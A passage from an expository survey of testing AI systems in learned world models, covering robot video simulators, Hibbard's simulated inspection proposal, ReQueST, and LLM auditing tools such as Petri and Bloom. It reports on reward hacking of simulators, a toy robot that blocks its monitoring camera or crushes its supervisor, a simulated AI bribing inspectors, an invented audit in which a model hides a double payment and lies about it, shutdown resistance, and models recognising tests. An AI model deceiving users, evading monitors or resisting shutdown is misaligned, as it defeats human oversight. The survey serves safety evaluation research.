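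This handles a change from one listed condition to another. Someone still has to list the conditions and collect images for each. If nobody recorded images in fog, neither table contains information about it.

### Testing a guarantee in a new environment

Even under fixed conditions, the entries in a confusion table are estimates. In the invented example, 20 errors in 200 images at the edge give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15% for the true error rate, and 40 errors in 800 images at the centre give an interval of about 3.6% to 6.7%. If both rates are at the top of their intervals, the probability of leaving the runway within 20 steps is about 17% instead of 8.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for their results, but their software could not finish the calculation within two hours for horizons longer than four steps.

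*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such ranges into the model itself. A model checker then looks for the worst case the ranges allow. This gives a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, which holds with a chosen confidence in the data. The guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the data.

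For a new environment, they collect new data and work out which error rates are plausible. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. They then compute the probability that the new rates lie inside the old ranges. If that probability is high, the old guarantee probably still applies. If it is close to zero, the old guarantee is no longer justified, although the system might still be safe.

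The researchers also tried this on two tasks other than taxiing. In the first, a simulated agent has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model guaranteed success with a probability of at least 58%. On four new data sets from the same environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. The researchers then shifted the position estimates by at least 2.45 units in ten different environments. The confidence fell to 0.0000 in all ten, and the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, below the guaranteed 58%.

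These confidence values are medians over the model's states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little new data would otherwise lower the result. But up to half of the states can have a lower confidence than the median, and an aircraft may spend most of its time in those. Their formal guarantee for a new environment requires the whole model to fit. The researchers also excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the original model, so the experiment does not show how the test handles small changes.

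## Robots tested inside learned video simulators

The taxiing studies used hand-written equations for the aircraft's motion and a learned model only for its camera images. Nobody has comparable equations for a robot arm that folds a towel or lifts a carrot out of a bowl, because the outcome depends on friction, soft materials and exactly where the fingers touch. Researchers therefore train a video generator to predict the whole scene, including how objects move, and run the robot's policy inside the generated video.

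Developers test robots in learned video simulators mainly because testing on hardware takes so much human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Developers want to use the simulators to rank policies, estimate how often a policy fails, and find hazards that they can then confirm on hardware. A simulator that is good enough for one of these uses can still be misleading for another.

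### One simulated run

Ma and colleagues describe a closed loop:

1. The simulator starts from a real camera frame of a scene that is not in its training data. The policy gets the same frame and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl".
2. The policy outputs an action, usually a short sequence of arm and gripper movements.
3. The simulator generates the frames that should follow from those movements. Most simulators start from random noise and remove it in several steps, guided by the earlier frames and the action.
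4. The policy gets the generated frames in place of camera images and picks its next action. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends.
5. A person, or a language model that accepts images, watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The simulated success rate is the share of runs that the judge counts as successes. Each generated frame becomes input for the next, so errors can build up over a run. The Tε bound would limit their effect, but using it requires knowing the error at every state, which nobody can measure for video.

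The judge makes mistakes too. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o to judge recordings of real robots. GPT-4o rejected 19% of the successes in one data set but rarely accepted a failure, so such a judge makes policies look slightly worse than they are.

Ma and colleagues took 324,000 short generated video segments from entries to a public competition, chained them into long runs and had people score the outcomes. A simulator's usefulness for evaluating robots depended mostly on whether it kept following the robot's actions over a long run, and less on how realistic individual frames looked.

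### Correlation and ranking errors

Most studies report the Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates. If policy i has real rate xᵢ and simulated rate yᵢ, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

It equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, whether or not the simulated rates equal the real ones.

The other common score is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, so swapping two policies with similar real success rates raises it only slightly.

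Here are four policies in two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Simulator 1 has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, yet it overstates every success rate. Policy A, for example, fails in 80% of real runs but only 40% of simulated ones. Simulator 2 swaps policies C and D, whose real success rates differ by 20 percentage points. Its MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.1, and its correlation is 0.8.

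The correlation also depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points and are unrelated to how good a policy is. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 25/√(25² + 8²) = 0.95. If the policies are more alike and their success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, it will be about 0.45. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also warns that agreement depends on the policies tested, since a new policy may reach new states or exploit a flaw in the simulator.

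### Ranking policies

Quevedo and colleagues tested their method, now known as WorldGym, by comparing its video simulator with LIBERO, a hand-built physics simulator that they used in place of the real world. On four groups of tasks, a policy called OpenVLA succeeded in 47% to 91% of LIBERO runs and 16% to 69% of video runs, and both simulators ranked the groups in the same order. But when the researchers added three levels of random noise to the policy's actions, the video simulator overestimated its success. The policy's success rate fell to 9%, 6% and 0% in LIBERO, compared with 50%, 28% and 12% in the video simulator.

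The video simulator again ranked the noisy versions in the correct order, but it did not rank them correctly against the original. Without noise, the policy's average success rate over the four groups was 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the video simulator. The simulator scored the least noisy version at least as high as the original, even though the original succeeded about seven times as often in LIBERO. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator is more likely to show false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

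Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison, with over 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator built on the company's Veo 2 video generator. Eight versions of a policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second runs. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, although success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robots.

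The team also tested the best version in unfamiliar scenes. They edited photographs to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, and built the same scenes with real props. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and the new object the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The videos also showed that many failures happened because the robot reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl. Policies were harder to rank with new objects because they all did badly.

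*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more varied set of 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs for each, and found a correlation of 0.88 between real and simulated results. Its simulator was trained on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, largely unsupervised, using ideas generated by a language model. The play included many missed grasps, slips and collisions, which are seldom found in human demonstrations. Simulators trained on human data matched real results less closely. Some of the remaining scatter must come from the small number of real runs per policy, since 10 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

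*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation with results from real robots, 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. The October study tested six policies in the same 90 sessions each, 540 evaluations in all, with GPT-5 as the judge. But the simulator replayed actions that the policies had already taken on real robots, so no policy responded to a generated frame. The result shows that the simulator can predict the outcome of known actions, which is easier than replacing the real trials. The correlation is also uncertain because the study covered only six policies. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998.

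Closed-loop results can also be good, but they vary widely between simulators. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for its own simulator and 0.33 for an earlier one, Ctrl-World, across 12 combinations of policy and task. One simulator in *Compression Forcing* (2026) ranked a weaker version of a policy above the fully trained one. When limited to two noise-removal steps per prediction, some simulators in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reversed the ranking of two well-known policies.

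The evidence supports using a good simulator to rank policies whose performance differs clearly, on tasks similar to its training data. It is weaker for choosing between close candidates, which is often what a developer needs to do. *PrimeSim* (2026), which used LIBERO as the reference, includes a comparison simulator that had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own simulator ranked all eight correctly. Accuracy on one task also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six simulators on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and which one was most accurate depended on the task.

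### Estimating how often a policy fails

Several simulators overestimate the success rates of weak policies and underestimate those of strong ones. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) evaluates a policy at four stages of training. The real success rates were 0%, 63%, 80% and 87%, and the simulated ones were 14%, 56%, 58% and 69%. The simulator ranks the four stages correctly, but the strongest policy appears to fail more than twice as often as it really does. In *ProWorld*, a policy with no real successes has a simulated success rate of 18%, according to the line of best fit. Adding recorded failures to the training data lowered this to 11%.

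Overrating weak policies is the more dangerous error, and it probably comes from training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, simulators trained on human data most often erred by showing a success where the real robot had failed. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tests for this error by giving a simulator the actions from a failed attempt and measuring whether the generated video is closer to a recording of the failure or of a success.

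In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the bias without collecting more failures. They altered recorded actions so that some grasps should miss, and generated videos of the results. Nobody knows exactly what should happen in such a video, but people can spot defects, such as an object rising although the gripper missed it. The researchers trained a network on human labels of these defects, then used its scores to train the simulator by reinforcement learning. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

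They then replayed 240 runs by four policies, of which 96 had succeeded and 144 had failed.

| Simulator | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Error in overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | +0.4 points |

The reference was again a physics simulator, and DreamTrue's training data included other runs from the same simulator. The overall error was small because the two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out, but the average error for a single combination of policy, task and visual setting was 7.1 points.

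The mistakes no longer cancel out for a reliable policy. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of real runs and DreamTrue's error rates stay the same. The simulator shows 11.5% of the successes as failures and 91.7% of the failures as failures, so the simulated failure rate is

0.99 × 0.115 + 0.01 × 0.917 ≈ 12.3%.

If the real failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the simulated rate rises only from 12.3% to 13.1%. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but does not bring the simulated rate closer to the real one. Simulated runs alone therefore do not give a trustworthy failure rate, especially for a policy that rarely fails.

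### Policies that exploit the simulator

Optimisation makes these errors worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that it can favour actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts too optimistically. Picking the policy with the highest simulated score has a similar effect. If 20 policies are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the top scorer will look about 15 points better than it is, on average.

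Yin and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real robots. They took policies that had learned from only five to ten demonstrations and trained them further by reinforcement learning entirely inside a simulator, using either PlayWorld or a simulator trained on human demonstrations. They ran 20 hardware trials for each version. Training in PlayWorld improved real success rates by up to 65%. In the other simulator, the gains were smaller and training became unstable because the policy learned to exploit failures that the simulator did not detect, and its real success rate then fell.

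PlayWorld's better data did not stop policies from exploiting the simulator's errors. When training went on for too long, policies kept improving in the simulator while getting worse on the robot. Small errors in depth or contact change which actions succeed in the simulator, and a policy can learn actions that succeed only there. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training. They also found that some policies learned actions that made sense only in the simulator but still performed well on the robot, perhaps because the situations that triggered those actions never came up.

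A high score in the simulator where a policy was trained is therefore poor evidence that the policy works. Wang and colleagues argue that an evaluator's value depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates and on whether it simulates the conditions the system will meet.

### Correcting the estimate with real trials

A small number of real trials can turn a biased simulator into a source of valid estimates. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. A developer picks some test scenes at random and runs the policy in each of them twice, once on the robot and once in the simulator. The developer also runs the policy in many more scenes in the simulator only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

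real success rate ≈ average of the simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs,

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The second term measures the simulator's bias and removes it. The confidence interval remains valid even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator does little to narrow it.

The error counts from DreamTrue show how much precision a developer might gain by adding simulated runs to real trials. If a policy succeeds 40% of the time, 100 real trials alone give a 95% interval of about ±9.6 percentage points. With a very large number of simulated runs added, the interval depends almost entirely on how often paired real and simulated runs disagree. It narrows to ±7.8 points at Ctrl-World's rate of 39 disagreements in 240, and to ±6.1 points at DreamTrue's rate of 23 in 240. Reaching ±6.1 points with real trials alone would take about 250 of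 them. The gain comes from agreement on individual runs, which a correlation between policies' success rates does not measure.

This makes simulated runs useful for estimating ordinary success rates, but not for showing that a failure is very rare. If the simulator misses a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, 100 paired trials will probably miss it too. The interval also applies only to the tested policy and the kind of scenes sampled, so a new policy needs new paired trials.

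### Finding hazards

A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to find hazards, because a developer can check each hazard on hardware. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes such a search. The team generated tabletop scenes containing a hazard and paired them with instructions that left room for a mistake. They used a language model to keep only the cases in which a robot would need both the image and the instruction to recognise the danger. The team then ran the policy in the simulator and looked for unsafe behaviour.

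In one simulated video, the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touches a person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot made the same unsafe movements. Once someone has reproduced such findings, they no longer depend on the simulator's accuracy, and the same is true of a model checker's counterexamples.

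Examples support this use, but the team does not report what share of simulated hazards failed to appear on hardware, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A false alarm wastes only a real trial, whereas a missed hazard may go unnoticed until the robot is in use. Simulators that show failed grasps as successes will miss some hazards, such as a glass slipping out of the gripper. The Veo simulator has trouble with small objects and close contact, and in one video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Its runs last eight seconds, so it cannot show dangers that take longer to develop.

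## Simulated futures shown to human inspectors

Engineers can check a video simulator's prediction that a robot will touch a person's hand by rebuilding the scene with the real robot, but they cannot do this for a plan that would take years and affect a whole society. Bill Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) proposes that people inspect such plans before anyone switches the AI on. The proposed system would learn a world model, run a proposed AI inside it, and display the resulting futures. Inspectors would look for anything that would harm people, without having to specify a property in advance as they would for a model checker.

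### Learning a model by watching

In Hibbard's framework, an AI takes an action at each step and receives an observation. The history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The first part of his system is a learner that takes a history and returns a program that could have produced it. The learner needs data on the results of actions, but for safety it is not allowed to act. Hibbard therefore has many separate human-level AI agents, which he assumes are safe, talk with people while the learner observes.

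The learner picks the program

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) ρ(q),

which means the program q with the largest product. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in the history, given the actions. The prior, ρ(q), is 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit divides it by four. By Bayes' theorem, the product is proportional to the probability of q given the history, so λ(h) is the most probable program.

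Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the action. If the observations are 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives slightly less, 0.5³ = 0.125. But if the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is four times as large, so the learner picks it. After 300 observations in the same proportions, the first program's likelihood is about 11 times the coin program's, which outweighs the coin program's larger prior.

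Hibbard proved that a finite computation can find λ(h). One way to see why is to consider a program that lists the observed history. Its likelihood is 1, so its score equals its prior. Any longer program scores less, because its prior is smaller and its likelihood is at most 1. The search can therefore be limited to the finitely many programs that are no longer than this one. But in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard says that finding the best model would take far more computing power than anyone could build, so real systems would have to approximate it.

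### Running the proposed AI

The proposed AI has a utility function u, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The value of a history is

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The AI takes the action a that gives the maximum. The program λ(h) then draws the next observation at random, using its own probabilities, and the two repeat this until a fixed end time. The people in the simulation are part of the program.

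Because the observations are random, Hibbard would run many simulations and show them side by side. He had helped write Vis5D, a program for exploring weather simulations, and wanted a similar display combined with something like Google Earth. Inspectors could zoom in on any place, move forwards and backwards in time, and compute statistics such as people's health and wealth. They would see only a sample of futures, which might not include a rare disaster.

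### Whether the model has to be accurate

Hibbard says the simulations need not predict the future accurately. The proposed AI plans with the same model that generates its simulated surroundings, so they show the futures it would try to bring about, given its beliefs. In his book, he imagines a company that tells its AI to maximise profits. If the AI steals in the simulation because the model predicts that nobody will catch it, the designers should reject the profit-maximising utility function, even if the police would catch the AI in reality.

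This works for harmful plans that appear in the simulation, but a harmless run is weaker evidence, because an AI's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its utility function. Suppose an honest sale gives the AI a utility of 1, and a fraudulent one gives 3 if undetected and 0 if detected. If the probability of detection is p, fraud has an expected utility of 3(1 − p), so the AI prefers it whenever p is below 2/3. If p is 0.8 in the AI's model, inspectors see an honest AI. If the AI later learns that p is 0.5, it will commit fraud, even though its utility function hasn't changed. The simulated AI keeps the model it started with, whereas a deployed AI might go on learning.

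Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *AI Risk Demos*, using a grid world that Stuart Armstrong introduced in *A toy model of the control problem*. A robot earns rewards for pushing blocks into a hole. Its designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects one going in. The robot can earn more by first pushing a block in front of the camera. In another version, a person inside the grid supervises the robot, and the robot can crush them.

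Branwen describes a robot that plans by tree search, trying out sequences of moves in a model of the grid. If the model leaves out the person's role as supervisor, crushing the person brings no benefit, and the best plan is to push in one block as fast as possible. If the model includes the rule that the run ends after one block unless the robot has crushed the person, the best plan is to crush the person and push in every block. The robot's rewards are the same in both cases. Branwen built only a version that learns by trial and error, which took perhaps 100,000 attempts to find the camera trick. Branwen reports no results for tree search, but the two plans follow from the rules of the game if the extra blocks are worth more than the extra moves.

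More computing power can have the same effect as a better model. Branwen suggests that a robot might usually find the harmless plan with 1,000 rounds of search and the harmful one with 10,000. Armstrong wrote a working version, *Toy model of the AI control problem*, in which a robot with a planning depth of 20 blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes.

Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the inspection whenever the AI's model or computing power improves. They could also run the AI with models that give it more opportunities than they think it has, as a cautious engineer includes the fire door in the model of the delivery robot's building, but someone would still have to think of those opportunities.

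### An AI that tries to influence its inspectors

A good enough model of the world would include the inspection system. Hibbard worries that the simulated AI could work out that it is in a simulation and that people will watch it. It might then offer them a bribe through speech or writing in the simulated world. For example, it could promise to work for them in the real world if they change the simulation to raise its utility.

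Hibbard proposes that the utility function refer only to the simulated world, so that changing the real world has no value to the AI in itself. Utility should also be zero at every step after the end time, and nobody should look at a run until it has finished. The AI then gains nothing by making an offer, because it can no longer gain utility by the time anyone reads it. Hibbard also warns against running simulations at the same time, because people could carry influence from one to another.

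The cut-off distorts the simulated AI's behaviour near the end, because it ignores later consequences that a real AI would care about. If utility stays constant, the share of total value more than n steps ahead is γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, an AI 100 steps from the end ignores about 37% of the value, and the share falls below 1% only when the end is about 460 steps away. Hibbard therefore recommends running the simulation past the period the inspectors want to examine.

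In the 2012 paper, Hibbard calls these issues subtle and writes, "I do not claim they are completely resolved." In his book, he uses the argument to conclude that the AI would not behave well in the simulation just to get released. The argument depends on the AI having the utility function its designers wrote down. But designers do not write down the goals of a network trained on data, so they cannot simply add a cut-off. Current language models can also sometimes recognise a test.

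Hibbard thought the greatest risk came from the inspectors, who might be tempted to let a powerful AI act for them in the real world. In the book he recommends publishing all test results. He also argues that developers should test an advanced AI even if someone has proved it ethical, just as chip makers test processors whose designs they have proved correct.

### ReQueST and hypothetical behaviour

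The experiment closest to Hibbard's proposal is ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley and DeepMind described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Like Hibbard's proposal, it shows people behaviour generated by a model, but it uses their judgements to teach the AI what to aim for. A user labels each step of a short clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward network learns to predict the labels. The finished agent plans by trying out actions in the model and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

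ReQueST searches for four kinds of clip. One kind has the highest predicted reward, which reveals behaviour that the network wrongly scores as good. Another has the lowest, which produces examples of danger. The others are clips on which several copies of the reward network disagree, and clips unlike any the user has labelled. The search maximises

J + w · log p,

where J measures how well a clip fits one of these aims, p is its probability according to the model, and w sets how much realism matters. In a car racing game, clips that did not have to follow the model were hard to understand, so the researchers required every step to follow it.

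They tested ReQueST on recognising digits, on the racing game, and on a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal without entering a trap. They wrote the navigation model by hand and trained the racing model on recorded driving. The "users" in all three experiments were programs that knew the correct labels. The two baselines used real behaviour from the training environment, either random or chosen to maximise the current predicted reward.

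In the navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the test. At first, the reward network wrongly predicted high reward for moving past the goal, further up and to the right. The clips with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. These clips showed what the agent would aim for, so inspecting them exposed the mistake before anyone deployed the agent. With ReQueST, the network learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The baselines did not learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

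Charts in DeepMind's summary, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), show that the ReQueST agent reached the navigation goal in roughly 60% to 80% of runs, so avoiding the trap did not guarantee success. In the racing game, its score peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation tasks without changing the starting conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Its advantage on those two tasks came from showing users situations that the training environment rarely produced.

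### Real people and a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. An agent had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off, and one apple was behind a gate that opened with a switch. Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the platform, which supplied about 10 million frames for the world model. They then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

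The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced the number of unsafe acts during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining unsafe acts were all mistakes that contractors made while exploring.

In another version, the distance between two blocks set the agent's reward, and touching them counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a high reward and ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

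Rahtz and colleagues hoped to check the finished agent by running it in the learned simulator, as Hibbard had proposed, but their model was not good enough. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulations sometimes became a jumble of colours. The agent could still plan with the model because it looked only 100 steps ahead and then started again from a real image, whereas an episode could last 900 steps. The researchers instead tuned the reward network by how well the agent did in the real environment, which they note would not be possible in a real-world application.

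They also found a fault in the agent's behaviour. A hand-written rule gave the agent a bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant it had eaten an apple. But the agent sometimes walked up to an apple and turned away, which also triggered the bonus, and then repeated this.

### How much people can judge from a clip

In a more recent method, people play inside the learned simulator. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same racing game. A user drove for about five minutes, including deliberate mistakes, then compared pairs of clips from these drives and marked any that were unsafe. By comparison, ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, or about four hours for 75 clips. When the researchers gave both methods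 the same kind of labels, the driven clips were more varied and led to higher scores, although the difference in scores was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

This experiment also tested how good the world model has to be. The standard model learned from 600 recorded games. A model trained on only 25 could barely generate bends, yet the car still drove fairly well. With 10, the car could no longer plan successfully. People's judgements of crude clips were still useful, which gives Hibbard's claim some support, but an agent that plans with the model needs it to be reasonably accurate.

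Inspectors' mistakes mattered most when a clip showed something unsafe. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car's score fell only slightly. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the method partly withstood error rates of up to 10% but broke down above 15%.

People can also reward an error in the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) describes two generated paths to the same goal, one taking seven steps and the other three because it passes through a wall. Someone asked which path does the task better may choose the shorter one, which teaches the agent to exploit the error. *RENEW* instead asks people which path is more physically realistic and uses their answers to correct the world model.

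Spotting a car on the grass is much easier than judging the years of simulated history that Hibbard wanted to display. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully assess an agent that runs a city's public transport or plans a long course of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise even when they see them.

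## Language models tested in worlds played by other language models

Hibbard wanted inspectors to watch a whole simulated society, but developers who test current language models simulate something much smaller, such as an office with a few colleagues and an email account. One language model plays the people and the software, the model under test acts in the scene, and another model reads the transcript and scores it. The first model serves as a learned world model. It makes up the result of each action using what it learned from its training text about how offices, customers and computers behave.

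### One simulated audit

The language model under test is the target, the one that plays its surroundings is the auditor, and the one that scores the transcript is the judge. To find out whether the target hides its own mistakes, for example, a researcher gives the auditor a short written instruction, called a seed, to test for that behavior.

In this invented case, the auditor makes the target an accounts assistant at a dental supplies firm. It writes the target's standing instructions and describes three tools for searching the ledger, paying invoices and sending emails. Playing the finance manager, it asks the target to pay the week's invoices. The target calls the payment tool for each one, and the auditor makes up the confirmations. The target then searches the ledger, and the auditor invents a result showing that the firm had already paid one of the invoices, for £4,200, on Tuesday.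 When the manager asks whether everything went through, the target replies that it did, without mentioning the double payment.

The auditor can rewind the conversation to just before that question and try a different one. This time the manager asks directly whether the firm has paid anything twice, and the target denies it. The judge reads the transcript and gives it a high score for deceiving the user. No money has moved, because the ledger is only text the auditor wrote.

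### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version of Petri, an open tool for audits of this kind. Anthropic ran each target through 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript for behaviors such as deceiving users, helping with misuse and taking drastic steps nobody had asked for. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by acting on its own initiative and then misdescribing what it had done when questioned.

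Newer language models have since replaced these, but Petri is still in use. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute used it to test whether language models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool stays independent of any AI developer.

Petri looks for many kinds of trouble at once. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a language model works out what to look for, invents scenes that might bring it out, and plays them. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and 7 or more counts as an occurrence. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 language models: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage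 on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. They ran 300 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total.

Nobody knows the true rate of such behaviours, so the researchers also tested Bloom on faults they had planted. They instructed Claude models to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid the instruction from the auditor and the judge. Bloom gave the instructed version clearly higher scores than the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary version showed about as often.

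The choice of auditor had a large effect on the scores. One quirk was to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. The instructed and ordinary versions differed on this quirk by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points for the other auditors. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring out the behaviour.

### How well the judge agrees with people

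Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judges. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the transcripts in the same order, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The correlations probably overstate how well these two judges match the hand scores, because the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying the judges' mistakes.

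A judge can rank transcripts well and still be too harsh or too lenient, which would change how many score 7 or higher. There is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.1 avoids this problem, since it and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. The few large disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the score depends on whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may be unable to tell.

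### What a transcript is evidence of

A language model's reply depends on the text it receives and on chance. The target is therefore as likely to give a particular reply to the auditor's text as it would be if the same text came from a real user and real software. If the scene is plausible, a bad act in it is evidence that the target is disposed to act the same way in real use. A robot simulator has to predict accurately what would happen next, but the auditor only has to produce a scene that could occur.

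An audit doesn't show how often such scenes occur. Anthropic says that Petri's absolute scores depend on the number of seeds that invite each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing targets.

This also limits what a clean result can show. By the 3/n rule, 362 clean transcripts would put the failure rate below about 0.8% only if the transcripts were independent and the scenes were drawn at random from real use. But Petri's seeds were written to provoke trouble, and each seed supplies two of the transcripts. A clean set therefore bounds the target's behaviour only in scenes like those the auditors played. The transcripts also sample only some of the possible paths, so they don't give a model checker a complete graph to search, although researchers can fit Markov chains to records of agents' actions.

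The accuracy of the simulation matters again when a test depends on how people would react. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run an influence campaign, and classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

### Telling a test from real use

Current language models can often tell a test from real use, as Hibbard feared. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and showed them to 12 language models. They asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

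The researchers then computed the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 language models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested did best among that company's models: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4.

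Format may explain part of this, because the tests included many short exam-like questions, while the real transcripts included many coding sessions. The ratings also depended on which language model wrote the replies. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude as more realistic than real ones with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a language model would notice without being asked. That assumes the model answers the questions honestly, which nobody has tested.

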